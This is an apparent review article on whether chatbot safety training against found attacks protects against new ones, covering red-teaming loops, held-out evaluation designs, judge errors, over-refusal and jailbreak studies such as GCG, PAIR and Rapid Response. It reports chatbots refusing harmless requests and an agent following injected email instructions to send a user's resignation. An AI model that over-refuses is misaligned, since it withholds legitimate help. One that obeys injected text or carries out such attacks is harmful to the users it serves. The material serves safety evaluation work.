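# Generalization of Chatbot Safety Fixes from Found Attacks to Unseen Attacks

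## Finding failures, training on them, and the attacks that remain

Most chatbots now run on a large language model, a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Chatbots sometimes insult users or help with things their developers forbid. Developers therefore attack their own systems first, a practice called red-teaming, and then train the chatbot, or a filter around it, on the inputs that caused trouble. This training should help with those inputs. Once the public has access, though, it matters more whether the training also protects against inputs that nobody had tried.

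Nearly all developers of state-of-the-art models train them on attacks, a method called adversarial training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), yet attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the method "a standard but flawed defense" and cites a competition that found more than 60,000 exploits against 19 AI systems in production. It also credits developers with making safeguards much more laborious to get around.

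### Where offensive replies come from

A language model learns its habits from its training text, much of which developers collect from the internet. In the usual sequence described by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, this first round of training gives a model general abilities along with some tendencies its developer does not want. The developer then curbs those tendencies with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of good answers, and with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for answers people prefer. The unwanted tendencies may survive this further training, and attackers can try to bring them back.

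Some bad replies can be traced to a chatbot's training text. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) found that a joke a chatbot told about dyslexic people appeared 546 times in its training text. Other failures came from the chatbot going along with a question's premise or invitation. Offered a superpower, for example, it chose invisibility so that it could spy on people. In conversations under attack, the chatbot's chance of giving an offensive reply also generally rose with the number it had already given.

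Users can steer a chatbot into such replies on purpose. In March 2016, Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter for Americans aged 18 to 24. According to CNN (2016), Tay picked up new language from the people who talked to it and would also repost anything a user sent after the words "repeat after me". In less than a day it was tweeting praise of Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline. In its public apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Microsoft described the filtering, user studies and stress tests that came before the launch. It wrote that it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", and that it was now working on the specific vulnerability. Fixing that vulnerability would have stopped the people who had used it, but would have done little about the next vulnerability.

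Researchers often cited Tay as a reason to design chatbots with hostile users in mind. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) cited it when proposing a loop in which crowdworkers attack an offensive-language filter, the researchers retrain it, and the crowdworkers attack again.

### The find-and-fix loop

Suppose a museum puts a chatbot on its website. A tester types, "Which visitors get on your nerves?" and the chatbot replies that people who can't read a floor plan are idiots. The developers pair the question with a better answer, which says that the floor plan is confusing and the staff are happy to help, and train the chatbot on the pair. The tester asks again and gets the polite answer. Then a colleague who hasn't seen the first question types, "If you could close the museum to one sort of person, who would it be?" The chatbot replies that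 it would keep out the idiots who can't read a floor plan.

The saved question is a found attack because someone discovered it before the fix and it was included in the training. The colleague's question is an unseen attack. Together, the two testers have completed a four-part loop once.

The process starts with a search method that produces candidate attacks. Paid crowdworkers can write them, as can a language model that is given suitable instructions or trained by reinforcement learning. Gradient-guided search can also find them, using the chatbot's internal calculations to work out which changes to an input make a bad reply more likely. A person or a classifier then judges which replies count as failures. Developers then apply a fix and retest the chatbot.

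Developers have several kinds of fix to choose from:

- Unlikelihood training lowers the probability that the chatbot gives the recorded bad reply to the recorded input.
- Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a safe reply that someone has supplied for that input.
- Reinforcement learning lets the chatbot produce its own replies and rewards it for those the judge accepts, such as a refusal.
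- Training a filter on the found attacks leaves the chatbot as it was and blocks the input, or the reply, before it does harm.

The training method affects which failures remain. Unlikelihood training specifies only what to avoid, so the museum's chatbot might stop calling visitors idiots and call them fools instead. Rewarding refusal can lead to over-refusal, where the chatbot passes the retest by declining every question about visitors but is useless to the museum.

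Mistakes by the judge are harder to notice. If a classifier misses an insult, that exchange never enters the training set, and if the same classifier scores the retest, it will probably miss the insult there too. The measured failure rate then falls while the chatbot keeps producing insults of that kind. A retest that only replays the saved questions also can't detect what the museum's second tester found.

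### A language model as the attacker

Hand-written attacks are slow and expensive to collect, so Perez and his colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, used a language model to write them. Their target was Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model that behaved as a chatbot because every conversation began with a hand-written introduction. A second copy of Gopher wrote the questions. To detect offensive replies, the researchers trained a smaller version of Gopher on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a collection of conversations in which paid people tried to provoke chatbots.

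They compared four ways of producing questions. In zero-shot generation, the simplest, Gopher repeatedly continued a text that began "List of questions to ask someone" until it had written half a million different questions. In few-shot generation, the researchers put five of those questions into the prompt as examples, favouring ones that had drawn offensive replies. In supervised learning, they fine-tuned the question-writing model on its earlier questions that had drawn such replies.

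The last method was reinforcement learning. The question-writer received a reward of −log(1 − *r*), where *r* is the judge's estimate of the probability that a reply is offensive. The reward is about 0.7 when *r* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *r* is 0.99. A model trained on this reward alone tends to end up repeating one successful question, so the researchers added a penalty, with weight α, for drifting away from the model's starting behaviour. A lower α let the model drift further.

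The table shows the attack success rate, here the share of questions that drew an offensive reply, and Self-BLEU, which measures how much the questions' wording overlaps. Higher Self-BLEU means less varied questions.

| Source of questions | Attack success rate | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 |
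| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 |
| Human attackers | 11.7% | 48.5 |

Even the weakest method found 18,444 failures. The method with the highest success rate succeeded largely by repetition, with 78% of its questions containing the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. It also produced the narrowest training set, so a developer who trained on it would mostly teach the chatbot to handle a single idea.

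People and software also found different attacks. About 36% of the human attackers' questions were themselves offensive, against 2.3% of the software's zero-shot questions. Of the 100 noun phrases most likely to mark an offensive reply, 37 were absent from the human-collected dataset. A fix based only on the human attacks would have included no examples of those phrases, though it might still have covered some of the behaviour behind them.

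Perez and colleagues suggested repairing a chatbot by deleting offending passages from its training text, blocking certain phrases, or rewriting its introduction. They also suggested unlikelihood training, reinforcement learning, and training the attacker and chatbot together so that each round of failures is used in the next round of repair. They expected such fixes to make the deployed model much harder to exploit. Because they left the training to future work, their experiments show how many failures a search can find but not whether a fix would stop other attacks.

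A defender has to stop every attack, because an attacker needs only one success, and the number of possible inputs is enormous. Suppose a fix reduces failures to one attempt in a hundred. If attempts succeed independently, someone who makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). Attacks that work on one model often work on others, which saves the attacker effort.

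The defender has advantages too. Internal red teams can send as many queries as their computers allow, look inside the model, and search for attacks before outsiders do. Going first is probably the most valuable advantage, but it helps only to the extent that fixes for the attacks they find also cover the ones outsiders think of later.

### New in what respect?

An unseen attack may be nearly identical to one used in training or have nothing in common with the training attacks, so the claim that a fix generalizes means little without a description of how the unseen attacks differ from those used in training.

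Wording is the easiest part of an attack to change. The museum's second tester wanted the same insult as the first but asked for it differently. A chatbot that fails when only the wording changes has learned something close to a list of forbidden questions.

An attacker can also keep the wording and change the target, meaning what the chatbot is supposed to say or whom it is supposed to say it about. Perez and colleagues had Gopher write question templates with a blank for a group of people, then filled the blank with many groups. The share of offensive replies varied greatly between groups. Preventing offensive replies about one group is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot won't give them about others.

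A new search method can produce a very different kind of attack. Gradient-guided search often produces gibberish, which Perez and colleagues deliberately avoided because they wanted questions a real user might ask. Training on one kind of attack may not help against the other. New human attackers also bring their own slang and grudges, even when they follow the same instructions as earlier ones. An adaptive attacker, who studies the fixed system and adjusts, is even harder to stop.

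The kind of harm can also be new. The half-million questions that drew offensive replies from Gopher also drew 1,709 replies that copied at least 13 consecutive words from its training text. When the researchers asked for phone numbers instead, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained one, and some belonged to real people. A classifier trained to detect offensive language isn't designed to flag either problem, so a fix based on its labels would have no examples to learn from.

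In practice, several of these things change at once. A new group of testers will use new wording and may pick new targets, so if the failure rate jumps when they arrive, the jump alone isn't enough to tell which difference caused it.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Much of the recent evidence concerns jailbreaks and prompt injections, which have little to do with rude chatbots. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give a reply its safety training was meant to prevent. The attacker is usually the user, who might ask the model to play a character without scruples. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from a source that has no authority to give them. The text may be in a web page or email that the model reads while working for someone other than the attacker. NIST traces many such weaknesses to the fact that language models receive instructions and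 data through the same channel. The two categories overlap because an injected instruction can contain a jailbreak.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example from Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent (a model that clicks and types on the user's behalf). OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email with hidden instructions in a test inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed the instructions, and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained the agent on attacks its software had found and shipped the new version to all Atlas users. It calls this process a "discovery-to-fix loop", and it follows the same steps as the museum example (search, judge, fix, try again). OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, so it expects to keep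 the loop running.

The evidence on all three problems is worth considering together because in each, developers train on attacks they have found and hope to stop ones they haven't. Prompt injection has also attracted some of the largest efforts. For *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI trained an attacking model against a varied set of defending models, rewarding the attacker for causing failures and the defenders for resisting while still finishing their assigned work. Rewarding finished work discourages defenders from becoming safe but useless by refusing everything. The accompanying paper, *GPT-Red* (2026), directly tests protection against unseen attacks by keeping whole scenarios and whole classes of successful attack out of training. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records prompt-injection success rates declining over time.

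The numbers do not carry over directly to offensive speech, though. Software can check whether an agent sent a resignation letter, but whether a remark about floor plans is an insult or a joke depends on who is judging. A chatbot can also make such a remark without an attacker, in answer to an innocent question.

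## How to test a fix on attacks it was not trained on

A held-out test keeps some attacks out of training and then tries them on the fixed chatbot. If a museum's developers shuffle a hundred saved attack questions, train their chatbot on eighty and test it on the other twenty, they will find out whether it has merely memorised the eighty, but they will learn little about how it handles attacks unlike the ones they saved.

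### Seven held-out designs, from weakest to strongest

The order is approximate because a strong design done carelessly can be easier to pass than a weak one done carefully.

The weakest design keeps the same search method and changes only its targets. The museum's tester still asks who annoys the chatbot, but asks about teachers or tour guides instead of visitors. A chatbot that passes has learned more than politeness about visitors, but it may still fail when someone asks in a different way. Developers also need to check that the targets vary. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, found that the prompts in one published attack set shared a single underlying request and differed mainly in the string of characters added to it. The study built a replacement set with 850 different requests and also ran them without the added strings, which helps show whether a detector reacts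 to the request or to the string.

Developers can make the test harder by holding out the same attacker's strongest attacks. They can rank attacks by running each one many times, as *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) does, and then train only on the weaker ones. A good result shows that the fix works on stronger attacks than those it was trained on, though all of them share one attacker's habits. Developers should also rerun the held-out attacks just before applying the fix, because chatbots usually vary their replies at random. An attack saved after a single success may work only one time in ten, so it would probably fail a retest even without the fix.

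Many attacks have settings, such as which character the chatbot should play or how long the cover story runs. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that a success rate measured at one setting doesn't show how typical that setting is, and they want researchers to report results across the whole range. Developers can test a fix across settings by training on some and holding out the rest. If the fix also works on the held-out settings, it covers the strategy and not just one version of it, but this doesn't test strategies that were absent from training.

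Developers can also hold out whole scenarios or domains, as OpenAI did for *GPT-Red*. For filters, they usually hold out an entire dataset. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 18 datasets with about 105,000 harmless and malicious prompts, and trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of a language model reading them. He measured each classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). One classifier scored 0.997 on new prompts from the same datasets, but 0.912 when he held out each dataset in turn.

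Much of that difference seems to come from quirks of the datasets. Another classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, so a filter can score well by learning the quirks of particular datasets rather than the features that attacks share. A good score on an unfamiliar dataset largely rules out that explanation, but it still covers only a fixed set of prompts written by people who had never seen the filter.

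Testing a fix on attacks from a different search method shows whether it relies on patterns specific to one attack generator. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) trained a defence that adjusts selected parts of a model, using plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks, and jailbreaks from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a gradient-guided search that adds strange-looking text to a request. The defence rejected 96.58% of attacks on average. When trained on plain harmful requests alone, it still rejected 96.44%, so it had apparently learned to recognise harmful requests even in disguises that were not in its training data.

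That kind of success may depend on the request staying visible inside the disguise. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) trained on attacks that wrap extra text around an intact request, and held out six attacks that rewrite the request itself, along with one unusual wrapper. This is a harder test than swapping one wrapper for another. A near-perfect score is a reason to check how different the held-out attacks were from the training attacks. A detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) caught 99.98% of attacks from families left out of its training, with no false alarms. However, all four families tried to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions, and this shared goal may have made them easier to recognise.

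New people bring ideas that no existing search method would produce. NIST has worked with AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute on a large public competition in which participants tried to invent new attacks on AI agents. If a fix holds up in such a competition, it has withstood ideas from outside the developers' own team and tools. The result still depends on who took part, how long they had and what they stood to win. Once saved, the winning entries become a static test set for the next fix.

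The most demanding design uses an adaptive attacker who knows how the fix works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes an adaptive attack as a loop in which a person or program proposes attacks, scores the results, and uses the promising ones to propose better ones. Running a well-known search program unchanged doesn't count, however long it runs, because nobody has adjusted it to the defence. Testers should also state whether the attacker can see only the chatbot's replies, the probabilities behind each word as well, or the whole model. Security researchers normally assume that attackers know a system's design, so a fix that works only while its design stays secret would fail this test.

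Attackers of this kind broke 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. A fix that withstands such an attacker has passed the best test available, but the result applies only to that attacker, with the access and budget it had. Nasr et al. write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

### Attack success rates and what to compare

Researchers use "attack success rate" for two quantities. The rate per attempt is the share of attempts that succeed. The rate per test case is the share of test cases in which at least one attempt succeeds, where each test case is a particular bad reply that the attacker wants. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a study of software that attacks from the viewpoint of invented characters, reports the rate per attempt and the share of rounds with at least one success.

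The success rate per test case rises with the number of attempts, so two such rates are comparable only if both attackers had the same number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method could pick the best of 392 replies to each request, while the second got only one reply. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98% (1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup>).

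They then sent a Llama 2 chatbot 160 plain requests from another study, fifty times each. They used no jailbreak and set the chatbot's replies to be highly random. The chatbot complied at least once with 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% with about fifty attempts, although a different judge produced that figure.

The average failure rate per attempt isn't enough to work out the share of test cases on which at least one attempt succeeds. Two chatbots can each fail on 10% of attempts, even if one fails 10% of the time on every case and the other always fails on one case in ten and never on the rest. After twenty independent attempts at each case, an attacker would have succeeded on about 88% of cases with the first chatbot and 10% with the second.

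To judge a fix, developers need success rates from before and after it, on both the trained and the held-out attacks. Call the rates on trained attacks T<sub>0</sub> before the fix and T<sub>1</sub> after it, and the rates on held-out attacks H<sub>0</sub> and H<sub>1</sub>. The generalization gap is H<sub>1</sub> − T<sub>1</sub>. The relative reduction is 1 − T<sub>1</sub>/T<sub>0</sub> on trained attacks and 1 − H<sub>1</sub>/H<sub>0</sub> on held-out ones. Two invented fixes show why the gap alone can mislead:

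| | Trained attacks | Held-out attacks | Gap | Relative reduction, trained | Relative reduction, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix A | 60% → 2% | 20% → 6% | 4 points | 97% | 70% |
| Fix B | 60% → 2% | 6% → 6% | 4 points | 97% | 0% |

Both fixes have the same small gap, but Fix B did nothing for the held-out attacks, which were weak to begin with.

A gap of zero between the success rates of training attacks and new attacks can also hide a partial failure. In *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025), a system wrote blocking rules from one set of attacks, and researchers then froze the rules and tried 260 new attacks. One got through (0.38%), the same rate as on the training attacks. But the rules stopped only 178 of the new attacks and missed almost a third. A separate check on the chatbot's replies caught another 81.

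An average success rate can hide an attack type that the fix missed. Suppose ten attack types each succeed 40% of the time, and a fix cuts nine of them to 1% but misses the tenth. The mean falls from 40% to 4.9% ((9 × 1% + 40%) / 10). But an attacker who tries each type once, with independent attempts, still has about a 45% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99<sup>9</sup> × 0.6), compared with 99% before the fix (1 − 0.6<sup>10</sup>). If the attacker notices which type still works, five tries with that type alone have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Developers should therefore report the success rate of the worst attack type alongside the mean.

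### When no attack succeeds

If nobody succeeds in 180 attempts, the true success rate could still be well above zero. With a true rate of *p* per attempt, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)<sup>180</sup>. This drops to 5% when *p* is about 1.7%, so the test rules out only higher rates at 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

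The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and drawn from the mix of attacks the developer cares about. Testing 180 rewordings of one question gives much weaker evidence, because the chatbot will tend to handle them all the same way.

Even large benchmarks can include too few requests for each kind of harm to measure failure rates precisely. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on plain harmful requests and the same requests disguised by jailbreaks, using 24 requests for each of 11 kinds of harm. A model that handled all 24 plain requests for one kind of harm safely could still have a true failure rate of almost 12% for that harm. The researchers withheld each model's results for individual harms because they couldn't yet give margins of error that included the judge's mistakes.

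### Mistakes by the judge

A judge can miss the same kinds of failures that the fix misses. Suppose 20% of attacks on the museum's chatbot produce an open insult and another 10% produce a sarcastic one, and the judge catches 90% of the open insults but only 10% of the sarcastic ones. The measured failure rate is then 19%. The developers train on the failures the judge caught, nearly all of them open insults, and open insults fall to 1% of attacks while sarcastic ones stay at 10%. The measured failure rate falls tenfold, to 1.9%, but the true rate falls only from 30% to 11%.

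Real judges miss as much as this imaginary one. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven safety judges in Chinese, and all of them missed most of the unsafe replies written as acrostics. *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (2026) found that GPT-4o recognised only about 22% of unsafe Arabic replies.

Using several judges may not solve the problem. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), one automated judge flagged 6,642 replies to attacks as harmful, but human raters found only 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced selection of these replies, four other automated judges did little better than guessing. For some requests, they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. The selection was probably harder than usual, since the first judge had already misclassified every harmless reply in it, and it contained none of the harmful replies that judge had missed. The study also didn't test replies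 from adversarially trained models, which may be even harder to judge.

Sometimes a judge misses harm because of its instructions. *IatroBench* (2026) looked for medical answers that could hurt someone by leaving out important advice. Its main judge gave a harm score of zero to 477 of the 551 answers that a structured check had flagged. Doctors who used the same scoring guide mostly agreed with the judge, so replacing it with a person would have changed little. The researchers suggest that models trained and tested with such a guide could leave out important advice more and more often without anyone noticing, though they didn't measure the effects of training.

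A crude judge can mistake a refusal for a successful attack because of its punctuation. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, first scored replies by searching for standard refusal phrases. Attacks seemed to succeed 40.8% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B but only 16.8% on the older Llama-3-8B. The search recognised only straight apostrophes, so it counted at least 80 refusals with curly apostrophes as successful attacks, 49 of them from Llama-3.1-8B. When a language model was used as the judge instead, the rates were 18.4% and 17.2%. Niloy and Rahaman hadn't yet validated either judge against human labels.

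A judge's errors matter more when its error rates differ between the systems being compared. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*), where *α* is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of acceptable replies that it flags. In one example, two systems both fail half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. Similarly, a chatbot's measured rate can change after a fix even if its true rate doesn't, because a fix often changes the style of its replies.

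A judge's error rates can change from one set of replies to another. When Maple and colleagues compared the MLCommons judge with human labels, it missed 16.4% of violations and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe replies. If it had flagged the same share of safe replies on the benchmark, every model would have had a reported failure rate of at least 37.9%, but the average under attack was 18.65%. Its error rates on the benchmark must have been different, so researchers can't use the measured rates to correct the scores. It is safer to have people label samples of replies from before and after the fix, including replies that the judge passed.

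### Leaked and outdated attacks

Test attacks sometimes end up in the training data. Developers can remove exact copies by comparing the two sets. Near-copies are harder to catch, as are published attacks that were in the chatbot's original training text. Developers can also train against a public judge until the judge accepts their system's replies. For these reasons, the MLCommons team keeps its attacks and the details of its judge private, although the plain requests that the attacks are built from come from a public practice set.

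Old attacks may fail for reasons unrelated to the fix. Nasr and colleagues criticise the common practice of testing defences on fixed lists of attacks that worked against earlier models. The MLCommons team couldn't always reproduce published attack success rates. It suspects that older models were easier to attack, and that the original researchers sometimes defined success more loosely.

Attacks tuned to one model also tend to work less well on another. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) used GCG to build attacks against a small Qwen model, and it succeeded on 99% of cases within ten steps. The attacks succeeded on only 15% when copied to a larger, newer Qwen model. A developer who replayed them on the larger model after applying a fix might wrongly credit the fix for the drop. Running the same attacks on the larger model without the fix would prevent that mistake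 and expose attacks too weak to be useful in the test.

### Refusing everything

The MLCommons team calls a chatbot that refuses everything "vacuously safe". Three of the eight models in its benchmark gave fewer unsafe replies to disguised requests than to the same requests in plain form. These models may have detected the disguise and refused because of it, but they may also have misinterpreted the request, or the judge may have misinterpreted the reply.

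Developers can check for over-refusal by sending harmless prompts along with the attacks. Ordinary prompts, such as a question about opening hours, show whether the chatbot is still useful at all. Borderline prompts resemble attacks but deserve an answer. For the museum, "Which visitors have the most trouble with the floor plan?" sounds like an invitation to insult someone, but the staff might want to know. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, uses NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words that often appear in attacks. A filter that has learned to react to those words will block these prompts.

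It also helps to test a harmless request that uses the same framing as the attack. For example, if the attack got the chatbot to insult someone by asking it to play a villain, a tester can ask it to play a villain who recommends the museum café. If the chatbot refuses, it has probably learned to refuse the role-play and not the insult.

The measured rate of over-refusal depends heavily on which harmless prompts are used. The version of *AttentionSwitch* trained only on plain harmful requests stopped 1.48% of benign prompts in one test, but scored 10.32% on a separate measure of over-refusal. Some evaluations don't check for over-refusal at all. The best defence in Niloy and Rahaman's tests, a standing reminder to refuse harmful requests, cut attack success on one model from 50% to 10%, but they didn't measure how many harmless requests it refused.

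Even a low false alarm rate can block many legitimate messages, because most users aren't attacking anything. The system with frozen rules described earlier blocked 6 of 260 harmless prompts, or 2.31%. If one message in a thousand were an attack, a filter with that false alarm rate would block about 23 harmless messages for every attack it received.

### How much effort the attacker spends

Attackers who try longer usually succeed more often, so a success rate means little unless the tester also reports the effort behind it. Counting attempts isn't always enough, because some take far more computation than others. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. For each attack, they plotted the share of successful cases against the computation used so far and noted how much it took to reach 50%.

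The comparison covered three attacks. JailBroken picks one of eight ready-made disguises for the request at random on each attempt. Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) has a second language model rewrite the request after each failure. GCG needs access to the model's internals and tests 128 candidate changes at every step, so it requires by far the most computation.

Larger models were harder to attack, mainly with GCG. From the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to the 7-billion-parameter one, the computation needed to reach 50% success rose twentyfold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for JailBroken. Part of these increases arises because the larger model takes more computation to run. Within ten attempts, JailBroken still succeeded on 94% of cases against the larger model, compared with 99% against the smaller one.

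They also compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training by reinforcement learning. The costs below are in trillions of operations.

| Attack | Success within ten steps, original | Success within ten steps, safety-trained | Cost of 50% success, original | Cost of 50% success, safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailBroken | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
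| GCG | 36% | 67% | not reached | 189.0 |

The safety training used attacks in natural language, and it helped against PAIR, which also writes in natural language. Against GCG's odd strings of characters, the safety-trained model did worse than the original. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the training and test attacks, which is plausible, though they didn't run an experiment to confirm it. The result for PAIR also depends on how much computation the attacker used. The original model resisted better when the attacker used little, and the safety-trained model did better only when the attacker used more, so two testers who stopped at different points could have reached opposite conclusions about the same fix.

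These figures come from tests on fairly small models, with an automated judge and at most ten steps. None of the attacks adapted to a defence. Counting arithmetic operations also leaves out the attacker's own time, which is the main resource used when a person writes the attacks.

Researchers disagree about how much credit a fix deserves for making attacks more expensive. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all. They don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics chips can defeat it in a day. Ehghaghi and colleagues reply that attackers have budgets, and that making an attack expensive can deter people as effectively as making it fail. The right standard depends on what an attacker stands to gain. Few people will rent a computing cluster to make a museum's chatbot insult them, so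 cheap attacks matter most for that chatbot. An agent that can transfer money or send resignation letters gives attackers a reason to spend more, so its developers should test it with a much larger budget.

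## Rewordings and close variants of attacks already found

A fix that fails when someone changes a few words of a found attack is unlikely to stop a new kind of attack. Two experiments, one on small chatbots in 2019 and one on filters for large language models in 2024, measured how much protection a fix loses against reworded attacks. Both also tried to reduce that loss by also training on rewordings written by software.

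### Lowering the probability of listed replies

He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, wrote 500 malicious replies that a chatbot should never give, such as "you are stupid". For each reply, they used gradient-guided search to look for a message that would make the chatbot likely to give it. The search starts with random words and improves the message one position at a time, trying 100 promising words at each position and keeping the best.

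A reply counted as a "hit" if the search found a message that made the reply's words at least as probable as those of a typical real reply, even if the chatbot didn't produce it. In the chatbot trained on telephone conversations, a typical word of a real reply had a probability of about 1 in 43. A three-word insult plus the marker that ends a sentence could therefore count as a hit at a probability of about 1 in 3.4 million (1/43<sup>4</sup>). The hit rate measures how many insults the search could make unusually likely, not how often users would see one.

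Whenever the search found a hit, He and Glass adjusted the chatbot in two steps:

θ ← θ − α∇ log *P*(malicious reply | found message)

θ ← θ + αλ∇ log *P*(real reply | ordinary message)

Here θ is the chatbot's adjustable parameters, α is the step size, and ∇ is the direction that raises the probability fastest. The minus sign makes the malicious reply less likely, much as unlikelihood training does. The other step, with weight λ, trains on ordinary conversation so that the chatbot can still converse. He and Glass repeated both steps until the reply no longer counted as a hit. They went through the whole list 20 times and searched for new messages each time.

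To measure generalization, He and Glass wrote another 500 target replies and kept them out of training. They then ran the search again on the trained chatbot instead of replaying saved messages. But they used the same search method, and most of the new targets were close rewordings of the training targets, such as "you are so stupid".

They did this with three chatbots, trained on technical support chats, telephone conversations and film subtitles. The table gives the share of targets hit, with the relative reduction in brackets. For the last column, a paraphrasing model added four rewordings of every training target, for 2,500 in all.

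| Chatbot | Training targets, after training on 500 | Test targets, after training on 500 | Test targets, after training on 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical support | 16.4% → 0% (100%) | 12.6% → 2.0% (84%) | 12.6% → 0% (100%) |
| Telephone | 27.8% → 3.8% (86%) | 27.6% → 13.4% (51%) | 27.6% → 2.6% (91%) |
| Film subtitles | 40.7% → 5.8% (86%) | 36.6% → 12.2% (67%) | 36.6% → 6.0% (84%) |

The telephone chatbot shows the largest loss. After training, the search could still hit 67 of the 500 test replies, compared with 19 of the training replies. That is a lot of overfitting to specific attacks, given that the two lists differ by little more than an extra "so" or "really". Results were similar when the search also had to produce messages that read like ordinary English, with hits on the telephone chatbot's test targets falling from 21% to 9.4%.

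Training on paraphrases cut the remaining hits from 67 to 13, even though the paraphrasing model was clumsy and in one case turned a threat to kill into a threat of suicide. Some of the gain may have come from extra training rather than more varied wording, since twenty passes over 2,500 targets is five times as much training as twenty passes over 500. He and Glass didn't separate the two effects.

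The training seems to have taught the chatbots to avoid particular words, even harmless ones. Words such as "you" and "are" appeared so often in the malicious replies that the chatbots started to avoid them in normal conversation, and He and Glass had to exempt six common words and the end-of-sentence marker from the penalty. Even then, the chatbots gave a lower probability to almost every word of a malicious sentence, although only a few of the words made it malicious. He and Glass left open whether this kind of training could teach a chatbot to be polite.

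### A thousand imitations of one jailbreak

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) examines how much a developer can do after seeing one successful jailbreak of each kind. Its benchmark has six jailbreak strategies, including some that hide a harmful request inside another task or in a code and some that lead up to it over several messages. The researchers tested each fix on new requests that used the same strategies and on requests that used altered versions of them. An altered version might add misspellings, switch to a different code or wrap the request in a different task, as an attacker might do after a developer blocked the original.

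The systems under attack were GPT-4o and two smaller open models, each behind a filter called Llama Guard 2, which is itself a language model. Another language model read each observed jailbreak, summarised its strategy, and wrote imitations that asked for other harmful things. Peng and colleagues call this "jailbreak proliferation" and made 1,000 attempts per strategy. They then compared five ways of using the imitations:

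- A language model writes regular expressions, which are patterns of characters, and the system blocks any message that matches one.
- Fine-tuning trains the filter further on the imitations and on harmless prompts.
- A simple classifier learns to separate attacks from harmless prompts using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.
- The filter stays as it was but sees the five most similar known attacks alongside each new message.
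- A language model writes a reminder about safe behaviour, which the system adds to the user's message.

The fine-tuned filter did best. With one observed example per strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the original strategies and 93.6% on the altered ones. The remaining share of attack success was sixteen times as large on the altered strategies (6.4% against 0.4%).

Regular expressions also did well on the original strategies, with a reduction of more than fifteenfold from one example, but their performance dropped far more on the altered versions, probably because a pattern matches spelling. If the museum's developers block every message containing "close the museum to", an attacker can get past the block by writing "shut the museum to". A fine-tuned language model already associates the two phrases and can also respond to the structure of the whole message. The embedding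 classifier's performance also dropped a lot on altered versions, while the reminder sometimes worked better on them than on the originals.

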